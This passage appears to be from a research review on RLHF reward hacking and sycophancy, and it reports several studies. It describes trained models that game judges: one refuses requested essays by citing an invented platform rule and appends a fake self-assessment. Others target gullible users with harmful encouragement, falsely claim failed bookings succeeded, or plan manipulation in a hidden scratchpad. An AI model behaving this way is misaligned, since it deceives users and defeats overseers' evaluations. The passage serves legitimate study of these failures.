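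On held-out comparisons for these two tasks, the reward models' accuracies had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 replies, they gave the highest score to different replies more than half the time. Each model also scored its own top replies higher than the other models did, and the gap was larger when the other model came from a different pretraining run. During RLHF, the reward models' rankings of the policy's replies became less alike, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

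Part of a policy's apparent gain can therefore come from one reward model's quirks, even when every reward model learned from the same labels. Testing the policy with a second reward model fine-tuned from the same pretraining run would leave some of these quirks undetected. Eisenstein and colleagues found that averaging five reward models from different pretraining runs worked better than averaging five from the same run. In best-of-N sampling on the summarization task, the policy beat its starting model 90% of the time with the different-run ensemble, 87.3% with the same-run ensemble and 85.3% with a single reward model.

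Other errors were common to all the reward models. In the preference data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected assistant replies contained lists. After RLHF, roughly 50% did for three of the five reward models and for the ensemble of all five. On the summarization task, summaries doubled in length under the ensemble, although the raters had preferred only slightly longer ones. A second reward model would have rewarded both changes.

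The researchers measured less over-optimization when the judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data than when it was PaLM 2, a Google model that had never seen those data. Sycophancy could escape detection in the same way. If raters slightly preferred replies that opened with praise, all 25 reward models might learn to reward far more praise than the data contained.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a formal account of this result. As an ensemble grows, the policy trained on it converges to the best policy for the reward models' average reward. Averaging reward models therefore removes their independent errors but leaves any bias they share, just as averaging raters does.

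*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites the success of ensembles as a sign that some over-optimization exploits an individual evaluator's quirks. That is plausible, but averaging evaluators' scores would also reduce the harm from selecting on random error, so the improvement alone doesn't show that a policy had learned a particular reward model's weaknesses.

### An exploit that survived two swaps

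An advantage that persists after the evaluator is swapped can still be spurious. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the gold-model design, with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge that defined quality. They trained smaller judges on its scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned to do by imitating the gold judge's reasoning. They then trained policies against each smaller judge and had the gold judge score the policies.

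Most policies trained against the judges without reasoning reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, but their scores from the gold judge eventually fell, as earlier work would predict. Larger judges delayed the decline, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it. Policies trained against the reasoning judges got nearly perfect scores from their own judges and high scores from the gold judge.

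The researchers then read the replies of one of these highly rated policies, which they had trained from Llama 3.1 8B. When asked for a 350-word essay about habits worth changing, the policy refused, citing a made-up platform rule against writing essays. It then added a marker to suggest that the reply had ended, followed by an assessment praising the refusal as correct. The researchers inspected more than 100 replies and found the same strategy throughout. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to warn against it, without success.

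The exploit also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in training. On the creative-writing part of a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 chose this policy's replies over those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. This placed the policy, an 8-billion-parameter model, ahead of several much stronger models. The benchmark used different prompts from those in training and compared pairs of replies, whereas the training judge scored one reply at a time. Policies trained from two other starting models did not do as well on the benchmark.

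Ordinary agreement between judges did not predict which exploits would transfer. A 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with the gold judge slightly more than a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (87.8 versus 85.9). But when the gold judge evaluated the policies, the score of the one trained against the larger judge collapsed, while the score of the one trained against the smaller judge did not. Scores also collapsed for policies trained against reasoning judges that had not imitated the gold judge's reasoning. A likely explanation is that imitation gave the smaller judge some of the gold judge's weaknesses, so the outputs that fooled it also fooled the gold judge.

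A response that lacks the requested essay might still score well with an automated judge, but the person who asked for the essay would notice it was missing. Flattery might do the opposite, pleasing people but failing with a judge that has the facts. An experimenter therefore needs both human evaluators and automated ones, with the automated ones preferably from different model families.

### From a training reward to human judges

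Wen and colleagues trained policies on an automated reward, then evaluated them with human judges and against the correct answers. Their experiment is the best-known test of whether RLHF makes errors harder for people to notice, but it did not test sycophancy because no user expressed a belief.

One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The researchers trained two versions of the policy from Llama 2 7B, one using a reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other using a reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. The other task used APPS, a collection of programming problems, and rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests.

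The human judges were 35 people with experience in reading and question-answering, and 10 students who knew Python. The readers had the passage and three minutes for each question. The programmers had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. They judged answers to 250 questions in each task without knowing whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

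RLHF raised human approval in all three experiments but barely changed how often the answers were correct. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the judges accepted. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so changes in accuracy could not affect the comparison.

| Training reward | Rise in human approval (points) | False positives before RLHF | False positives after RLHF |
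|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| QuALITY, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| APPS, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The paper's headline increases of 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS are differences in percentage points. Carelessness is unlikely to explain them, because the readers used their full three minutes before and after RLHF, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the programs produced after RLHF. One program passed all four tests a judge had written, and the judge was certain it was correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests.

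The researchers also trained policies directly on correctness. Accuracy improved, and the false-positive rate rose much less than with the flawed rewards. This control makes it unlikely that reinforcement learning makes errors more convincing no matter what it rewards.

The policies kept their advantage when new human judges evaluated them but lost it when the researchers checked the answers. This suggests a fault in human judgment under time pressure. However, the new judges had not provided the ratings used to train the reward models, so the experiment does not test whether the original raters would have approved.

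### The failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, accept that training on human approval can reward misleading people, but object that the QuALITY experiment made honest success almost impossible. They inspected the code and found that the reward models were never given the story during RLHF, only the question, the two answers and the model's argument. The reward models could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it.

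The policy also lacked information, because the code cut each story to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 88.6% of the shortened training stories and 86.4% of the validation stories contained too little information to answer the question. In their own runs of the original code, the trained policies chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

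They first reproduced the original pattern for the reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes, in which reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. They then gave the policy and the reward model the full stories, replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 to handle the longer inputs. They also rewrote the prompts and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy now rose to over 70% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared.

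They ran one further test to isolate the effect of the missing text. They used the new model and prompts but kept the original restrictions on what the policy and reward model could read. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward hacking still disappeared. Access to the full story therefore explains much of the gain in accuracy, but it cannot by itself explain why the hacking disappeared. Either the new model or the new prompts could be responsible, and the team lacked the computing budget to test them separately.

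Another limitation of the test is that Chandna and colleagues counted reward hacking only when reward rose and accuracy fell. A policy whose accuracy stays at chance does not meet this definition, even if its arguments for wrong answers become more convincing. Only new human judgments would show whether this happened, and the replication did not collect any. The replication also covered only one of the three experiments. For the programming task, the critics found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. They suspect that this encouraged dense programs that were hard to read, but they did not retrain those policies.

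Wen and colleagues replied that they had made the supervision flawed on purpose. They withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who do not have time to check every answer against a long article. They added that many training frameworks shorten inputs, and that they had never prompted or fine-tuned the model to deceive people, or explicitly rewarded it for doing so. They still consider the deception unintended, although they acknowledge that intention is a matter of degree.

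The reply justifies treating the experiment as a model of weak supervision, but not as a typical case of RLHF. A hurried reader can still look up a quotation in the story, whereas the reward model did not have the story. The human results are still good evidence that a policy trained by an evaluator without the text can mislead people who have it, but poor evidence of how often this happens when the evaluator and the policy have the information they need.

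### An evaluator that cannot see the evidence

When an evaluator cannot see the story, its errors fit more than one Goodhart category. Suppose a model cannot tell which of two answers is right and always chooses the first, which is correct half the time. Correct answers are easier to defend, so its argument sounds convincing for 60% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. An evaluator that approves every convincing argument gives the right verdict 60% of the time. Training then makes every argument convincing. The model is still right half the time, but the evaluator approves everything, so the false-positive rate rises from 40% to 100%.

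Causal Goodhart describes this example best. Convincing arguments originally accompanied correct answers more often than wrong ones, but making an argument more convincing does not change what happened in the story. The example also fits the weaker reading of adversarial Goodhart, because training has fitted the policy to something the judge cannot check. Independent noise describes the error poorly, because other judges without the story would make the same mistake.

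Wen and colleagues changed several things at once when they replaced a reward model that had no access to the story with people who had access but only three minutes to use it. A more precise test would keep the same judge and add the missing evidence. If the judge then rejected the wrong answers, lack of information would explain the false positives. If not, the experimenter could allow more time.

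Raters often lack evidence when they judge sycophantic replies. For example, a rater who reads a user's account of a quarrel cannot ask the other person what happened. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Among conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality, sycophantic validation was the most common mechanism, and the most common subject was what other people were thinking or feeling. In many of these cases, a fact-checker would have no source to consult.

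### Different people and different questions

New raters will reveal a bias only if they do not share it. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who had chatted with a sycophantic model about a conflict trusted its competence as an adviser 8% more, and its morals 9% more, than people who had chatted with a non-sycophantic one. These participants had no connection with the models' training, so sycophancy probably doesn't appeal only to the raters whom AI companies employ.

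Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared approval with accuracy more directly. They tested GPT-5.4-mini with instructions to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and with no special instructions. On factual questions where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective version was accurate 81.9% of the time, the version with no special instructions 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%.

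In two studies with about 200 people each, participants discussed policy questions with one of the versions or used it for feedback on emails. They rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. The finished emails did not differ significantly in quality when scored by an automated grader blinded to the version used. The participants' approval therefore did not reflect the models' accuracy under pressure or a measurable improvement in the writing.

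However, the sycophantic versions did not get significantly better ratings than the ordinary one. This suggests that people penalize an assistant for challenging them more than they reward it for extra flattery. It could also mean that the ordinary version was already agreeable enough to get most of the benefit. The differences between versions came from prompts rather than training, so there was no original evaluator whose faults the ratings could reveal.

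The result of an evaluation can depend as much on the question asked as on who answers it. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 participants talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose one to continue with. 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. They were more likely than the other participants to say that the AI they chose had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it had given the most useful advice.

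A single overall preference combines judgments of accuracy, usefulness and enjoyment. If experts disliked a policy that users had preferred, the experts might be better informed, or they might have been judging the advice while the users were judging how pleasant the conversation was. Asking each group to rate the three separately would show which explanation is right.

### The GPT-4o update as an uncontrolled swap

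In a small A/B test against the previous version, users seemed to like the April 2025 update of GPT-4o, but some of OpenAI's expert testers had doubts. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

The A/B test barely changed the evaluator, because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of rating that the update's training had used as a reward. Users' side-by-side preferences and usage patterns added some independent information, but they came from the same population. A policy that had learned to earn thumbs-ups would probably do well on this test whether or not its answers were better.

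The expert testers were more informative evaluators because they knew OpenAI's written principles for its models, which discourage sycophancy. But their reaction does not identify the fault, because they had different conversations from the users and were testing a product rather than asking for help. Some were more concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's release checks also did not include a test for sycophancy, so the generally good results of its standard evaluations gave little assurance that the model was not sycophantic.

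In a controlled version, both groups would answer the same questions about the same replies from the old and new models. The experimenter would also need a version of the new model trained without the new rating signal, because the update also changed memory and other parts of training. With those comparisons, a difference between users and experts would be much stronger evidence that user ratings caused the problem.

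The public release was another uncontrolled test. OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday and by Sunday had concluded from early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, that the model was not behaving as intended. The same broad population that had liked the update in the trial helped reveal the problem, but more people were now using the model, for longer, and some were publicly sharing its worst replies. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, reproduces the company's first statement, in which OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

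### Asking again after the outcome

OpenAI's explanation suggests asking the same users for a second rating later. An immediate rating depends on what the user expects to happen, which the reply can influence. Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution. A good purchase is worth 1 and a bad one −1. If the assistant's reply makes the shopper 95% sure that a model qualifies, the purchase seems to be worth 0.9. If the real chance is 30%, it is worth −0.4 on average. A policy can earn higher immediate ratings by widening the gap between the purchase's apparent and actual value.

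In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with 200 participants in an imaginary online shop. A chatbot knew the products' features, which participants could not see. Participants asked it questions, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Those who bought something then learned whether it met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again.

The researchers had trained two versions of the chatbot. During training, a larger language model played the customer. It rated one version's service immediately and the other's after seeing a simulated outcome.

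| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Participants' rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average real value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Immediate ratings of the two chatbots were nearly the same, although one led people to make much worse decisions. This is strong evidence that the timing of a judgment can matter even when the judges are the same. The comparison did not include the untrained model, so it cannot show how much of the first chatbot's apparent advantage over that model disappeared. An expert with the product list would also have spotted the false claims immediately. Waiting for the outcome is more useful when no expert can know the answer in advance, for example whether an apology would repair a friendship.

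The shopping chatbot exaggerated what products could do rather than agreeing with a mistaken user, but Liang and colleagues also tested models trained with each method on a sycophancy benchmark. The untrained model scored 0.685, where lower is better. Training on immediate ratings raised the score to 0.700, and training on ratings after a simulated outcome lowered it to 0.667. These differences are in the expected direction but too small to be strong evidence.

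Users do not always recognize a bad outcome. In *Who's in Charge?*, conversations that risked distorting the user's judgment received more thumbs-ups than the baseline. Some users who sent messages Claude had drafted soon regretted it. But most of those who came to believe elaborate conspiracy theories, some of whom acted on them, kept expressing belief in them. Someone who ended a friendship because of an imagined plot might rate the assistant even higher a month later. For these users, a second rating would need to come with information from outside the conversation, as it did in the shop.

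### Swaps tried on sycophancy

Researchers have tried parts of this procedure on sycophancy, but no published study appears to have applied the whole series to one trained policy. Shapira and colleagues provide the closest evidence for the first swap. They found that three public reward models favored agreement on similar shares of prompts, which hints that reward models share an error. However, the three models did not share a set of labels, and the researchers did not train a policy on one model and score it with the others.

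Nobody seems to have brought back the original raters to judge a policy trained on their labels. This is the most important gap, because without that test an experimenter cannot tell whether the reward model captured the raters' preferences accurately. New users have judged sycophantic replies many times, but the replies usually came from commercial models whose training evaluators are unknown or from models that researchers had prompted to flatter.

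Many experiments check replies against the facts. Among those with a known training evaluator, the experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues comes closest to a controlled swap, because the final grader had not seen the rubrics used in training. Their policies would be a good starting point for the missing human comparisons. People could rate the same replies immediately and again after reading a correction of the user's mistake.

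## Training on raters with different weaknesses

An evaluator swap can show that a policy's replies fool some people and not others, but not whether training with different raters would have produced different exploits, because the policy trained on only one set of raters. An experimenter can test this by training a policy on ratings from a pool of raters who err in known, different ways, with a cue in each prompt about who will rate the reply. If the policy has learned to target its raters, each exploit will appear mainly when the cue indicates a rater it works on.

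### Building the pool

In the earlier example, one evaluator could check arithmetic but not chemistry, and the other could do the reverse. An experimenter can create these weaknesses by giving each rater an answer key for one randomly chosen subject. The two groups then differ in what they can check but not, on average, in patience or fondness for praise.

Before training, both groups of raters should score prepared replies that endorse mistakes in each subject and replies that correct them. If even the raters with the chemistry key score replies that endorse a chemistry mistake higher than replies that correct it, the two groups share a bias toward agreement, and the policy earns no extra reward by telling the groups apart.

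The cue can describe the weakness or be an arbitrary label, such as a color. An arbitrary label gives a cleaner test, because it shouldn't lead the starting model to endorse more chemistry mistakes for "red" raters than for "blue" ones. Experimenters also need to assign raters to prompts at random. If raters with the chemistry key judged most of the chemistry questions, the model could infer the rater from the topic, even without a label.

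### The contrast to compute

Suppose the trained policy endorses users' mistakes at these rates on new prompts:

| Cue in the prompt | Chemistry mistakes | Arithmetic mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Rater who cannot check chemistry | 60% | 15% |
| Rater who cannot check arithmetic | 20% | 45% |

The contrast is the difference between the two rows for chemistry minus the difference for arithmetic:

(60 − 20) − (15 − 45) = 70 percentage points

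With 200 test prompts in each cell, the contrast has a standard error of about 6 points. A policy that endorsed 40% of chemistry mistakes and 30% of arithmetic mistakes for every rater would have the same overall sycophancy rate of 35%, but its contrast would be zero.

Targeting requires both a positive contrast and that each exploit be more common with the raters it works on, as in the table. A policy that is simply more agreeable with one group can also produce a positive contrast. For example, if it endorsed 60% of chemistry mistakes and 20% of arithmetic mistakes for one group, but 30% and 10% for the other, the contrast would be 20 points.

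Cues can change sycophancy without any training on raters' weaknesses, so the experimenter should subtract the starting model's contrast, especially if the cues contain personal details. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a conversation with a fictional user before the prompt increased inappropriate agreement, even when that user was not the one asking. Placing a long analytical text there instead slightly reduced it.

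### Training on simulated users

No published study appears to have used the full design with two weaknesses. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) came closest. It trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on feedback from users played by other language models. In the first set of runs, every user rewarded harmful replies.

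| Environment | Situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | A user wants support for a harmful habit, such as gambling or theft | To encourage the habit |
| Booking-assistance | A booking tool always fails, and the user cannot see the error | To claim success or steer the user away from booking |
| Action-advice | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | To leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
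| Political-questions | A user with a strong ideology asks a political question | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Therapy-talk and political-questions are direct tests of sycophancy. Booking-assistance is mainly a test of deception.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 opening situations. In each round of training, the current model replied to a new sample of them, and a feedback model rated each reply from the user's point of view on a scale of 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, then updated the model with KTO, an algorithm that learns from separate good and bad examples rather than pairs. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising. The starting model had behaved well in almost all conversations, with exceptions in some that involved action advice, but harmful replies emerged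 within a few rounds.

The researchers then divided the therapy-talk users into "gameable" users, whose approval harmful replies could win, and everyone else. In the overspending scenario, for example, they told the feedback model that gameable users wanted the chatbot to affirm the decision to overspend and that the others wanted advice against it. They also gave the chatbot background notes that described gameable users as gullible or dependent on it, and the others as independent.

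When only 2% of users were gameable, the model still learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. Its treatment of gameable users was almost as harmful as when they were common. A forum post with the same title as the paper *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* suggests that the number of gameable examples matters more than their share, provided the model can tell gameable users from the rest.

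This experiment covers half of the two-by-two design, because only one of its two groups has a weakness. Adding users who reward harsh criticism of good decisions would show whether the model can learn a separate exploit for each group. The political environment already has four ideologies, each with its own preferences. Scoring the replies written for each ideology with the other three ideologies' feedback models would extend the test to a four-by-four table.

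Some evidence also suggests that the exploit changes when the evaluator changes. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking-assistance task, the model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but learned to talk users out of booking. The filter often missed this, although it was given the failed tool calls and instructions to watch for hidden errors.

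The same harmful behaviors emerged in Google's Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The researchers had tuned the training less carefully for these models and regard the results as a lower bound. These results make it unlikely that the behaviors are peculiar to one small Llama model, but the Gemma runs did not test whether models target a 2% minority.

### Cues that did not mention gullibility

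The notes had described gameable users as gullible, so the model might have relied on associations with gullible people from its earlier training. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with other cues and an even split between the groups.

In one version, gameable users differed from the others only in that their favorite color was red instead of blue. The model learned to target users who liked red faster than it had learned to target gullible ones. The researchers suggest that a safety-trained model may be more careful with someone it knows is gullible, and so be slower to try harmful replies.

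Another version had no background notes, and the opening messages revealed little about which group a user belonged to. The model struggled to tell the groups apart after one message but did so easily after two. When the openings were identical and the groups differed only later in the conversation, 75% of conversations with gameable users were harmful, compared with 20% of those with other users.

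The color result is the strongest evidence that the model learned targeting from reward. Nothing in ordinary text links liking red to wanting harmful encouragement, so the model must have learned the link from the feedback.

### Why standard benchmarks missed it

The researchers ran Sharma and colleagues' tests of answer and feedback sycophancy on the trained models. Training often had no effect on the scores, even when every user in training had been gameable. When 2% of users in therapy-talk were gameable, the trained model's scores did not differ from the starting model's.

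The benchmark prompts contain no sign that the user is gameable, so a model that gives harmful replies only to gameable users will behave normally on the benchmark. Averaging over all users would also hide most of the problem. If the model gave harmful advice to 80% of the 2% of users who are gameable and to nobody else, the overall rate would be only 1.6%.

Mixing HH-RLHF comparisons into the therapy-talk training as safety data improved the model's benchmark scores but hardly reduced its harmful behavior toward gameable users, so the benchmarks became more misleading.

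In the comments on the forum post, a reader asked what would happen if the benchmarks included the cues for gameable users. One of the researchers guessed the model would look much more sycophantic and said the team would try it. This inexpensive test would show whether a model that had learned to encourage gambling would also endorse the same user's factual mistakes.

The effects of exploitable users can extend beyond those users. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) simulated a mixture of benign and biased users and trained an assistant on the resulting conversations. When 10% of the users were biased, the assistant became less honest on general tests that put a model under pressure to lie. These tests differ from the sycophancy benchmarks, so the two studies do not contradict each other. An experimenter should therefore measure both the contrast between raters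 and any general rise in sycophancy.

### Fitting an evaluator without representing one

The therapy-talk policy is adversarial at least in the weaker sense, because training fitted it to the weaknesses of particular evaluators. But a rule such as "encourage users who like red" would get the same ratings as a plan to win approval from users who give it easily.

Williams and colleagues looked for signs of such a plan by asking a trained model to reason in a hidden scratchpad before replying. The model had been trained without a scratchpad, on a mix of users of whom 10% were gameable. They compared its reasoning for the same user with different character traits. When the user had the gameable traits, the model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often included plans to manipulate or deceive. In rare cases, it described exploiting the user's vulnerability without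 claiming any benefit to them.

The researchers give two reasons for caution about the model's written reasoning. Earlier work had found that such reasoning may not reflect the process that produces the answer, and it also looked like rationalization, since the model found some justification for whatever training had rewarded. In one test, thousands of doctors were certain, according to the notes, that a drug would kill the user, but 19 of 20 replies still recommended it. In one of those replies, the model misread the notes and claimed that the user would die without the drug. The system prompt may also have shaped the reasoning, because it instructed the model to keep asking why it held its goals. The researchers had found the reasoning too shallow without this instruction.

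Even if the reasoning is accurate, it is little evidence that the model was thinking about evaluators, because the examples printed in the paper mention users' trust and dependence but not their ratings. A model could represent vulnerable people in detail without having any concept of being graded.

The experiment cannot separate the policy's response to the user from its response to the rater because the same simulated person played both roles. A better design would have one person write the prompt and another rate the reply, with a separate cue for each. If the policy's sycophancy changed with the rater's cue while the user stayed the same, sensitivity to the user could not explain the change. The policy might still have learned only to respond to the cue itself, so researchers would also need to change what it believes about its rater, for example by fine-tuning.

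### Hiding who is rating

Williams and colleagues point out that a policy usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its reply. It can therefore exploit a weakness only if doing so raises its average rating across the pool. Raters who chat with the model, as the crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF did, are an exception because their messages may reveal what they like.

A separate experimental arm removes the information about who is rating but keeps the raters, prompts and rewards the same. If sycophancy falls, it depended on that information. If sycophancy stays the same, the more likely cause is a shared bias or a weakness common to most of the rater pool.

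The result also depends on how common the weakness is. Suppose an exploit gains g points with a rater who has the weakness and loses l points with one who does not. If the policy thinks that the rater has the weakness with probability q, the exploit pays when

q > l / (g + l)

In the earlier example, endorsing a chemistry mistake scored 1.5 with an evaluator who could not check it and 0 with one who could, while a correction always scored 1. So g = 0.5 and l = 1, and endorsing the mistake scores higher on average only if q is above two thirds. If half the raters know no chemistry, hiding the cues makes honesty the better strategy. But if 80% know none, the policy will endorse chemistry mistakes for everyone, including raters who can spot them. Hiding the cues would then remove the contrast in how the policy treats different raters and increase overall sycophancy.

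With a 2% minority and the same gains and losses, exploiting a cue would raise reward only if the cue were at least 98 times as common among gameable users as among others. The notes about gullibility identified gameable users almost perfectly, so they could easily meet that threshold, but clues from conversation may not. In the version with identical openings, the model gave harmful replies to 75% of gameable users and 20% of the others. At those rates, if 20 of 1,000 users were gameable, it would give harmful replies to 15 gameable users and 196 others, and would probably lose reward overall. The researchers note that the rates would depend on the mix of users. They tested weak cues only with an even split, so the 2% result does not show that a model can pick out a rare minority from subtle hints.

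Shuffling the rater labels is a better control than deleting them, because the prompts still look like those in the main arm but the labels carry no information. A difference between the two arms then can't come from merely having a label or a profile. The experimenter should also train a simple classifier to predict the rater from the rest of the prompt. If it does better than chance, the rest of the prompt still contains information about who the rater is.

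### Simulated users and real ones

One objection to the therapy-talk experiment is that language models played the users and the researchers told the feedback models what to reward. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, but argue that only a small minority of real users would need to give this kind of feedback. They add that people do reward validation, judge replies before the consequences appear and miss errors. They also cite Wen and colleagues' study, in which a policy learned to mislead real judges on lower-stakes tasks. Repeating the therapy-talk experiment with vulnerable people would be expensive and could raise ethical problems.

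This reply supports the claim that targeting could happen, but it does not show that real users reveal their weaknesses as clearly as simulated ones. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 530 people from 52 countries with copies of them played by GPT-4o. The copies were more alike than the people and restated details from their profiles much more often (3.62 on a ten-point scale, compared with 1.36). When a person became more sycophantic toward the model, the model's next reply tended to become more sycophantic too, but with simulated users it tended to become less so. These simulated users were not the ones in therapy-talk, but the results suggest that simulation can make a rater's type unusually easy to recognize and can distort how sycophancy develops over several turns.

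In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), Meta trained a reward model to predict which of its chatbot's replies would receive a "Love" reaction from real users, then used it alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety to optimize versions of the chatbot. Only about 0.1% of messages received the reaction, but the training set contained 100,000 of them. If a 2% minority of users reacted as often as everyone else, about 2,000 of these would be theirs, so rare feedback does not rule out targeting that minority at this scale.

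In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the strongest setting raised the rate of Love reactions by 28%. The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, and it began to end conversations unnecessarily. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, because messages with the word had been twice as likely as average to receive a Love reaction. The chatbot seems to have exploited a weakness of the rater pool as a whole. Love reactions rose most in role-playing, relationship support and companionship, but that result compares kinds of conversation and doesn't show whether raters differed. To test whether the chatbot targeted particular users, Han and colleagues would need to compare how often it said goodbye to users who had rewarded farewells before and to users who had not.

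Kirk and colleagues come closer to using real raters to compare visible and hidden cues. They trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B on ratings of chatbot replies that their participants had given two years earlier. One version received a learned code for each participant, and the other was trained on the pooled ratings with no information about who had given them. The participants then talked to both versions and two other models without knowing which was which.

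They rated the personalized version only 1.46 points higher out of 100 than the pooled one. Fine-tuning raised sycophancy by 0.50 on a ten-point scale, but this figure combines the two versions, so it cannot show whether personalization made a difference. The researchers acknowledge that the pooled version may also have inferred some preferences from the topics people raised.

Researchers could use the study's data to test for targeting by estimating how strongly each participant rewarded sycophancy in the original ratings, then checking whether the personalized version was more sycophantic with those who had rewarded it most. If the pooled version showed the same relationship, that would suggest the model had inferred something about the raters from their prompts. The original participants gave only about 46 ratings each on average, so comparing groups would be more reliable than comparing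 individuals. To separate the effect of the code from that of the prompts, researchers could give the personalized model one participant's code with another's prompts.

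## Changing what the model believes about its grader

A model trained with cues about its raters may have learned only to respond to those cues. To test whether it aims at approval, an experimenter can keep the prompts fixed and change what the model believes graders reward. Suppose a model that often agrees with mistaken users learns that graders give higher scores to corrections. It should start correcting users if it agrees in order to score well, but it should keep agreeing as often as before if training gave it only a habit of agreeing.

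Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, turned this comparison into a measure of reward-seeking. They use "grader" to mean a reward model in training, a scoring program in an evaluation or a monitor that watches a deployed model. Their measure does not distinguish between motives, because a model that values approval for its own sake and one that wants to avoid retraining would behave alike in the test.

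### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed models' beliefs by fine-tuning them on synthetic documents. They first described a world in which some false claim was true. A language model then extracted facts from the description and expanded them into about 4,600 articles, memos, papers and other documents, roughly 10 million tokens in all. One document reported that code with list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, passed the graders' quality checks 96% of the time. The documents described only what graders and other parties wanted and did not show models acting on those preferences, because the fine-tuned model could then have changed its behavior by imitation rather than because of its new beliefs.

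An early version of the experiment changed a model's beliefs about one party at a time. It failed because the model used those beliefs to infer what other parties wanted, a problem the researchers call belief transfer. For example, they trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then fine-tuned it on documents about a fictional EU law that required list comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to obey the law, so it started using list comprehensions. Similarly, a model that cared only about its users might infer that they like whatever graders reward.

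They solved it by teaching each model two conflicting preferences. In one copy of the model, the grader prefers a coding feature f and another party, such as users, prefers the opposite. In the other copy, the preferences are reversed. Both copies then do the same tasks, with prompts that mention no preferences. If R is the rate at which a copy uses f, the gap is

R(grader wants f, users want the opposite) − R(grader wants the opposite, users want f)

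A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. For most comparisons, the researchers calculated the gap in log-odds, because a rate that starts near 0% or 100% has little room to move in percentage points.

They also set users, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional EU law against one another, without the grader, as controls. If a model had only become better at acting on what it learned from documents, its gaps should grow for every pair.

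### Why the belief is not in the prompt

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would take far fewer resources than fine-tuning, but the model may not believe it, because the claims are false and sometimes absurd, such as that a company's leadership insists on for-loops. A capable model may also recognize the conflict as a test and do what it thinks the testers want.

Højmark and colleagues also tried the less resource-intensive version. It moved early and late checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model toward the grader's preference, but the effect did not increase consistently during training. With GPT-5.5, when the user's message described the conflict, the gaps favored the grader over users by 40 percentage points and over the leadership by 19. Adding a line that labeled the task "subtle_bug", which tends to make models reason about what a task is testing, turned these into gaps of 5 and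 9 points against the grader.

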